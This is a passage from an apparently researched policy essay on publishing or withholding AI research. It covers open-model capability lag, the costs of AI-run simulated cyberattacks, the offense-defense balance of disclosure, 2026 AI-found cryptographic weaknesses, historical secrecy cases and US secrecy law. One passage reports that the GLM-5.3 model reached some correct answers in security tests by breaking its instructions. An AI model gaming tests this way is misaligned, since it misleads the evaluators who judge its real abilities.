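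They traced most of the missing gain to the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used, so large training runs gain far more from it than small ones. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed.

A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the group with $100,000 would wait more than 16 years. The wait would probably be shorter, because $100,000 pays for a much larger run than those experiments used, and because the group could, like the s1 team, start from an open-weight model and train it on a stronger model's answers. The finding gives more reason to doubt that small groups could build a dangerous model from scratch than to doubt that they could adapt an existing one.

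### Do benchmark scores overstate what open models can do?

Open models tend to fall further behind closed models on tests that their developers have not seen. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points below GPT-5.5 (75.3% against 81.0%) on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. It scored 36 points below GPT-5.5 (41.7% against 78.0%) on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language. Some of the increase may come from differences between the tasks, but *How far behind are open models* compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

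Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Scores can also mislead in other ways. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by breaking its instructions. However, the model succeeded at multistage attacks in a separate evaluation by Irregular. A criminal has no reason to care whether a model breaks rules, but a tester who gives full credit for a shortcut may overestimate how well the model would do where no shortcut exists.

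The comparison may also omit the best closed models, because Epoch can score only models with enough public results and leading companies sometimes keep their strongest models private. When they do, the true gap between a laboratory's best model and the best downloadable one is larger than any published lag.

Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. People who keep their benchmarks private often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the score. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models have become more useful in practice. They say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers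 pay Anthropic for. Overall, the evidence suggests that four months is an underestimate of the lag for most practical purposes, but it gives much less reason to think that the lag is several years.

### What it costs to run the model

Someone who has the weights still needs hardware to run them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, which few people own but anyone can rent from a cloud company.

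A model can also do more when it uses more computing on a task. In the Lyptus study, with two million tokens to work with, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. Two groups with the same model file could therefore have quite different abilities if one has more computing power.

A single attempt at a simulated cyberattack is already cheap. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Taking over the harder Zero Energy network cost more, but the price fell between two versions of the same model. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took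 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. This simulated network had no human defenders and some of its usual protections were off, so breaking into a real company of similar strength would probably cost more.

Prices are a poor guide to how fast the underlying cost is falling. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed only about a factor of three per year to better algorithms. The rest of the decline could slow if chip prices stopped falling or companies stopped undercutting each other.

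Comparing an open model with an expensive closed one can also exaggerate the savings. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. CAISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model chosen for its low price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Much of the saving from an open model is therefore available from a cheap closed one, whose developer can still monitor the customer.

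None of these prices is much of an obstacle to an attacker with one target. They matter more to someone who wants to attack many targets at once, since a thousand runs at $168 would cost $168,000. A further fall in price would mainly let small groups afford to attack more organisations.

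## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Cheap attack runs also help defenders, because a company can pay for the same model that a criminal would use against it and fix whatever flaws it finds. Attackers and defenders can both learn from published research too, and the balance between them varies by subject. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at the University of Oxford, set out the factors that determine which side gains more. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a paper could do badly on their test and still be worth publishing.

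### What the balance depends on

Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude researchers' common argument that another team will soon publish the same thing, because every team could make that argument and then every team would publish. They want researchers to ask what the whole field should decide.

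To benefit from a paper, attackers must also understand it and have the money, equipment and skills to apply it. The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone": they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Who falls into that zone depends on what the researchers release. An original insight helps strong groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps weaker groups more, since a strong group could write its own from the paper. Model weights help people who cannot afford training.

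Defenders might also have known about a weakness before it was published. A warning helps them a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but little when the misuse is obvious. Its value also depends on whether a good defence exists. A small change fixes some weaknesses, but others come from how the whole system works, and some attacks can overwhelm any protection.

Someone then has to build the defence, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would work on it after publication, and whether knowing about the attack would help them. Sometimes it hardly helps. For example, publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped them build better bunkers.

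The defence also has to reach everyone at risk. A website's owner can protect all its users by changing the code once. But if millions of people have to replace hardware or change their habits, attackers may have years to use the published knowledge.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide to AI research

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can typically write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

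Fixing a published weakness can be expensive, as it is with locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because someone would have had to change the locks by hand, building by building.

People arguing over GPT-2 borrowed heavily from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped rebuild the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI was waiting several. A University of Washington team built a model, Grover, specifically to write fake news, and published the code. They argued that malicious people could easily build their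 own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept such arguments for software but doubt that they carry over to AI, because much AI misuse exploits the way people deal with one another. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. A detector might recognise the fake, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and handle false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team filtered out the articles that its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on them.

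"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. The paper bases this judgement on examples and does not count cases or measure harm. Most of the examples concern deception, which was the main worry in 2019. A model that finds software flaws is closer to ordinary computer security, because programmers can patch those flaws.

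But publishing a way to train such a model differs from reporting one flaw, because the model can find thousands. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to a powerful model, uncovered more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Programmers have to fix each one, and users have to install the fix. Disclosure favours defenders in software because patching is fast, so that advantage shrinks if models find flaws faster than programmers can fix them.

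### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It also lets a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer. Many current methods depend on mathematical problems that nobody has found a practical way to solve. Quantum computers, still under development, could solve some of these problems, so in 2024 the US standards agency NIST finalised three post-quantum standards that rely on different mathematics.

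On 28 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a further post-quantum cryptography standard. ITWeb reports that the discovery cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Publication helped defenders more than attackers in this case, because HAWK was not yet a standard and withdrawing it fixed the problem completely.

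On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind two of NIST's finished standards. The main result was a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer and would be far slower than known methods for keys of the size people use. Anthropic had sent the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of more than 20 cryptographers, concluded that the attack fell far short of compromising the standards. Publishing gave attackers almost nothing to use and let other mathematicians look for better versions of the attack.

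OpenAI and Anthropic were more secretive about the weaknesses they announced on 5 December, because these affect cryptography already in use. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which made its own announcement on 2 December. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but expected criminals and hostile states to get similar AI abilities eventually.

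The companies also say in their statement that the weaknesses have always existed and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* and other early reports had discussed the government's warning alongside those papers, so readers could easily have concluded that the papers caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

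### Would attackers have found the weaknesses anyway?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, defends this kind of research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), arguing that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. OpenAI and Anthropic cite her for the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

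Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her view and suggests that a third well-equipped laboratory could do the same. But OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best models in the world, and they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of what a state with less capable models could do, and almost no evidence of what a criminal group could do.

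Goldwasser's point is also about doing the research, and it does not settle whether to publish the method. A state with its own mathematicians and models may discover the method without help. A ransomware gang probably could not, but it might use a method that someone else had published and turned into software. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers when judging what publication adds. By that reasoning, the companies can keep looking for weaknesses while withholding the details, without contradicting themselves.

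The best argument for issuing a warning without publishing the attack is that most defenders don't need to know how the attack works. Replacements for the old method already exist, and a bank can install them without knowing what is wrong with it. A warning therefore gives defenders much of the benefit of publication without showing attackers how to carry out the attack.

However, the replacement takes a long time to reach everyone, and it cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an adversary stores encrypted data in the hope of reading it once the technology allows. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. An attack on a software flaw is useless against anyone who has installed the patch, but a method for breaking old encryption would remain useful for as long as the stored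 messages mattered to someone. There may therefore be reason to withhold such a method even after the replacement is complete.

### What the announcement gives away

The statement of 5 December gave mathematicians a hint about where to look. Hostile states also learned from it that data protected by some of the older systems may become readable sooner than they had expected, which gives them more reason to collect that data.

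Attackers can also learn from how better-informed companies react. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and could not yet give all the details. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from a common standard called P-256. This doesn't show that P-256 is weak, since post-quantum migration would require the same move. But an adversary can watch which systems well-informed companies replace first, and the companies can hardly hide this because their customers have to change software too.

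OpenAI and Anthropic probably consider the weaknesses important, even though they describe them as no immediate threat to the public. They know the details, and they brought forward the completion of their own migration by several years, even though rushing a migration is expensive.

Outsiders still cannot tell how practical an attack would be. *Nature* asked on 26 November whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and rumours then focused on RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method. Eurasia Review warned that the government's statement did not confirm the rumour, and that the reassuring reviews of Anthropic's papers did not cover any other discovery. The companies named no system in the statement of 5 December, so it did not establish whether RSA-2048 had been broken or how practical an attack on it would be.

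### How the migration is to proceed

The NSA addressed its advice to people who own, run or supply national security systems, which handle intelligence, weapons or classified data. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency wants owners to inventory where they use cryptography, including the signatures that devices check before installing low-level software. Owners should also require the NSA's approved quantum-resistant algorithms in every new purchase, plan to replace hardware where necessary and report the systems that remain vulnerable. New equipment should have enough memory and processing power to change algorithms again later, an ability cryptographers call agility. Operators should isolate and monitor anything they cannot fix immediately.

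Hardware is likely to be the slowest part to update, because some devices store their trusted keys in chips that the owner may be unable to update after purchase. This makes the problem more like the master-key locks than an ordinary software flaw.

Reports of the federal deadline differ. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* says that a presidential order this year moved it from 2035 to 2030. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* says that the order, signed in June, gives agencies until 2035, with tighter deadlines for their most valuable systems. Arab News says that American and British officials are aiming for the start of 2031. These accounts are compatible if the most important systems must move by the end of 2030 and the others have until 2035, but none of them says so. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum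 Cryptography* gives two dates for large organisations in Britain.

| Date | Who | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers of new US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms become compulsory |
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both finish moving their own systems, the critical ones earlier |
| 2028 | Large organisations in Britain | Migration plans are ready |
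| 2030 or 2035 | US federal agencies | Migration is complete; reports differ |
| 2035 | Large organisations in Britain | Migration is complete |

Suppose a hostile state needs one year to rediscover the weaknesses and can turn them into a practical attack. The two companies would have finished migrating by then. A federal system that moved at the end of 2030 would be open to attack for three years, and one that moved at the end of 2035 for eight. If the state needed five years, the system that moved in 2030 would be safe, but the one that moved in 2035 would still be exposed for four years.

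The November papers slightly complicate the migration. Anthropic says they lower its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics behind the two NIST standards it studied. CIRG still advises organisations to continue migrating, because much smaller quantum computers would break the older systems. It recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break more than one, and asks NIST to standardise more alternatives.

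### Publishing in tiers

Researchers can publish a finding openly and give the dangerous details only to people with a good reason to have them. The Grover team did this for a few months in 2019, when it published its code but asked other researchers to email for the weights of the larger version.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous genes. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI protein-design tools to rewrite toxins and other dangerous proteins, working only on a computer, and found that the screening software missed many of the new versions. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing and worked with them on an update. The updated tools still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

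The article explains the problem and the results, but leaves out the sequences and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by risk. Applicants must say who they are and why they want it, and experts review the requests. Other scientists can still check the work, but anonymous readers learn only that the weakness existed and how well the update performed.

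The arrangement suited this problem because few organisations write DNA screening software and the researchers could contact them privately. But nearly every organisation with a computer uses cryptography. A laboratory could brief browser makers, cloud companies and a panel such as CIRG, but it cannot vet every hospital and water company, and each additional briefing increases the risk of a leak. The laboratories may not be secure enough either. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that neither company's defences would withstand espionage by a foreign state.

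### What withholding costs

Only a small group of people can check OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims. The companies say that a system becomes trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break it, and the same applies to their assurance that the new weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards. Government experts have assessed the findings, which is better than relying on the companies alone. But Anthropic published its November proofs so that any mathematician could look for mistakes, and no independent cryptographer can do that for the December findings. Both companies also benefit commercially when people believe that their unreleased models can do remarkable mathematics.

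Secrecy also leaves room for rumour. Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, said that the people who kept Anthropic's November papers secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. He had a good case, since those papers posed no practical danger. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on journalists and commentators who would not wait. She thought responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing yet, and that the public was "largely fine". But she wrote this on 3 December, two days before the companies confirmed that they had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

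Small organisations may suffer most. A private briefing helped Cloudflare plan, but a regional hospital has only the public advice. The Paypers points out that the joint government statement contains no timelines, technical requirements or details of the affected cryptography. A hospital that can afford to replace only a tenth of its equipment this year needs those details to decide what to replace first. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warned that organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough.

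Withholding research can also weaken safety work. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued in 2019 that researchers need access to potentially dangerous language models to build protections against them. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are more sympathetic to secrecy, note that open publication lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. The new safeguards against attacks on cryptography could also hinder legitimate research, because academic cryptographers spend much of their time trying to break cryptographic systems and a model may be unable to distinguish them from criminals. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG whom Knodel quotes, wants considerable resources devoted to attacking today's cryptographic assumptions.

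CIRG has asked AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Knowing that a powerful model had tried for months to break a system and failed would help an organisation decide what to adopt. But if a laboratory published a complete list of the systems that resisted, readers could work out by elimination which ones had been broken.

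## Has restricting dangerous research worked before?

People have inferred secrets from missing publications before. In 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he guessed why. American physicists had agreed among themselves to keep dangerous results from Germany while continuing the research. Codebreakers, virologists and public-health officials have since tried to withhold findings, with very different results.

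### Nuclear fission

In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If each split also releases enough neutrons, they split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he urged colleagues at Columbia University to keep further work quiet. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" to the suggestion.

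In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He suggested that perhaps nobody should publish on neutrons from fission, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own fission work but not mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

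The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, persuaded Fermi to accept a majority vote, and he asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. By the end of March they had a workable plan. Physicists would send papers to journals, so that the submission date would prove who was first, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr accepted it despite his doubts.

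Joliot refused in early April. The official American history published in 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined. Weart found other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He worried that his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. He also thought that a bomb was many years away and that privately circulated papers would reach Germany anyway.

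On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support research. The plan had failed because one group refused, and that group's paper helped start the German programme that Szilard feared.

The Americans tried again in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him. German physicists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might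 conceivably have changed the course of the war. The effect of withholding it depended on a German mistake nobody could have planned for, but the mistake lasted because the correct figure was not in print.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of a route to plutonium, a bomb material, without realising its importance. Protests over the publication helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send him potentially sensitive papers. His committee approved the harmless ones and withheld the rest, promising their authors publication and credit later. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order. The Smyth Report describes the arrangement as still nominally in effect in June 1945, although few papers came in once most physicists had joined the war effort.

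The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The letter probably mattered little by itself, according to a review of David Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, and the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it. The Soviet programme began in February 1943 with about twenty physicists, the Nuclear Museum says elsewhere. Stalin made it a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. The missing papers revealed the American project to a careful reader, but the bombing of Hiroshima did far more to speed up the Soviet one.

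On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, written by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes two motives in *The Smyth Report* (2017). Scientists wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, feared that unclear limits would lead to constant leaks, so he wanted to show the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on it what they could now discuss. Under his rules, the report could include only facts that were already known, fairly obvious or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs".

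Even so, a sentence in the first edition mentioned an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium-producing reactors. The next edition left that sentence out. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the later edition but included the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who noticed this in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail.

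### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Anyone can scramble a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the matching private key that unscrambles it.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ kept this work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in *New Directions in Cryptography*, with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

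GCHQ's secrecy therefore kept the idea from the public for about six years and Cocks's method for less than four. The Americans did not know about the British work, so they did not even know that such a method was possible. But they needed no reactor or rare material, and the spread of computer networks gave mathematicians a reason to look for such a method. GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until 1997. By then the method had been public for twenty years, and the secrecy had been hiding only the fact that GCHQ found it first.

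The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, wanted to prevent more such surprises. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptographic research might break arms-export rules. After an outcry, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought an agreement with universities. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse.

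The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in 1989. Xerox had submitted a cipher design by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and agreed not to publish it when the NSA asked. But a reviewer passed the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Cryptographers had less reason to cooperate than the physicists Breit had approached, who were asked to trust other physicists during a war against an enemy they all feared. The NSA's work included breaking codes, and banks and companies at the time wanted stronger codes.

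### Bird flu that spreads through the air

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

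In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions of the flu papers without the details that someone would need to repeat the work. The board could not order the journals to comply, but they delayed the papers. The journals wanted a system for giving the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

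The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised papers. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board had also heard that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and nobody had found a practical and legal way to share them only with selected people. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the details stayed out of print for about six months after the board's first recommendation.

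Those months cleared up some misunderstandings about the danger but did not produce a vaccine or a way to share the papers selectively. The board had given no date or event after which publication would be safe. It was also trying to keep the details from some people while others, who monitor bird flu in dozens of countries, had good reason to want them.

### A new botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin causes paralysis and is one of the most poisonous substances known. In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported finding what they believed was a new type in a baby with botulism. Antitoxins against the known types did not seem to neutralise it well. Barash and Arnon published the discovery but withheld the gene sequence until an effective treatment existed, because someone might have used the sequence to make the toxin.

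Further tests showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that existing antitoxin could neutralise it. The sequence became public in late 2014, a little over a year after the first report. Arnon and Barash had chosen a clear condition for releasing it, and other scientists could check whether that condition had been met. But the danger was smaller than it first appeared, so the case is weak evidence about how well such an arrangement would work if a treatment took ten years to develop.

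| Case | What people withheld | How long it held | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | US physicists and editors withheld papers on reactors and plutonium | About five years, from 1940 | The bomb's use revealed the project, and the government published an account |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ withheld the idea and two methods | About six years for the idea, under four for Cocks's method | University researchers found them independently |
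| H5N1 | Journals held back two papers on a US panel's advice | About six months | The panel reversed its advice |
| Botulinum toxin | The discoverers withheld a gene sequence | A little over a year | Existing antitoxin worked |

### Did secrecy limit the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a dangerous technology that states contained, but secrecy explains little of that success. In October 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the Soviet Union might need six years to build a bomb, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. It took four, with help from spies. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although even poor countries such as North Korea and Pakistan learned to build them.

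Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most countries decided against the bomb. Allies promised to protect them if they went without it, and they risked sanctions or even air strikes if they tried to build it. Over time, most governments also came to see little value in having nuclear weapons. Those that still wanted a bomb needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes specialised plants, which inspectors can visit, and equipment that exporters can refuse to sell.

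The nearest thing to enriched uranium in AI is a large stock of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues, Robichaud, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, all make this comparison. It works fairly well for a state that wants to train the next frontier model, but much less well once a model exists, because a trained model can be copied any number of times, while each bomb needs its own uranium. The computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of fissile material a bomb needs is set largely by physics.

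Inspectors can also tell reactor fuel from bomb-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero see no such distinction in AI, since the same model might help one person design a drug and another make a nerve toxin. Someone with a model's instructions for a biological weapon still has to get DNA, equipment and a laboratory, none of which can be downloaded. An attacker breaking into a company's network needs no comparable physical materials.

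The politics of nuclear nonproliferation are even harder to repeat with AI. A security guarantee can persuade a government to give up a weapon, but it gives a ransomware gang no reason to do so. Governments could also give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, while giving up advanced AI would mean losing a technology they want for hospitals and businesses. Most AI developers are also companies. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Both writers would rather limit what states do with AI than try to restrict its development.

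Robichaud is more hopeful, because nuclear controls were weak at first too. They became strong only after about three decades and shocks such as India's 1974 nuclear test. That history is a fair reason not to dismiss a first treaty as useless. But open-weight models have been trailing closed ones by months, so a slow start would do far more harm in AI than it did with nuclear weapons.

### Which AI research could usefully stay secret?

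Withholding research worked best when few others were likely to make the same discovery. Measuring carbon correctly took skill, pure material and laboratory equipment, and the Germans got it wrong, whereas public-key cryptography took a mathematical insight that people at several institutions reached within a few years. It also helped if the secret had to be kept only for a limited time. American physicists mainly needed to stay ahead of Germany until the war ended, and the Californian researchers needed secrecy only until there was a treatment. GCHQ and the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers could not foresee a time when secrecy would no longer be needed.

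Withholding research can allow time to finish a defence that is already being developed, as in the botulinum case. Such a defence isn't strictly necessary, since none was coming for the atomic bomb, but without one, withholding research only postpones the danger unless the adversary disappears. Four cases can't prove any of this, and they probably make secrecy look worse than it is, because historians can't study secrets that were never revealed.

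General methods for training better models meet all of these conditions poorly. Many companies are looking for them, no planned defence would make them harmless, and a developer cannot name a date when its rivals will stop wanting them. DeepSeek took only four months to match o1, so a laboratory that withholds its training recipe is closer to GCHQ's position than to Breit's.

A flaw that an AI model finds in one program is a much better candidate for secrecy, because the secret has to last only until users have installed a patch. The same is true of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, if it works on a hosted model that the developer can fix. Delaying publication achieves much less if the jailbreak works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

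The protein designs in Wittmann and Horvitz's study also met most of the conditions, since a few software makers could fix most of the problem. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding are a harder case, because they have to stay secret through a migration of several years, and other laboratories may find them before it is finished.

Training data or methods that make a model good at designing pathogens are harder still. Few groups may be able to produce them at first, because good biological data comes from expensive experiments, and that is a reason to withhold them. But a vaccine against one virus does not protect people from the next one a model might help design. A laboratory that withholds such work therefore can't promise to release it once a single defence is ready, as the Californian researchers could. It would have to decide which defences would be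 good enough, and review that decision as other groups catch up.

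## Can the law keep AI research secret?

Breit's committee, the journals that delayed the bird-flu papers and the Californian researchers who held back a toxin's gene sequence all acted voluntarily. A government that wants to stop an unwilling laboratory from publishing needs a legal power. The United States has four that might apply to AI research, although Congress and successive presidents created them for government documents, nuclear weapons, patents and exports.

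### Classification

Most official secrets are secret because an official classified them. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A training method that a company's own staff developed with the company's own money normally meets none of these conditions. But if the Defense Department pays the same company to build a hacking model, officials can classify the results.

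Reporting a finding to the government probably doesn't by itself bring it under the order. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" about the weaknesses they had found in current cryptography. The companies had made those discoveries themselves, so officials probably could not have classified them without the companies' agreement.

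Classified information stays officially secret after a leak, and people with security clearances must still protect it, but that does little to stop anyone else from reading it. The government can prosecute the leaker, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that a public trial may expose more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline instead.

### Information that is "born secret"

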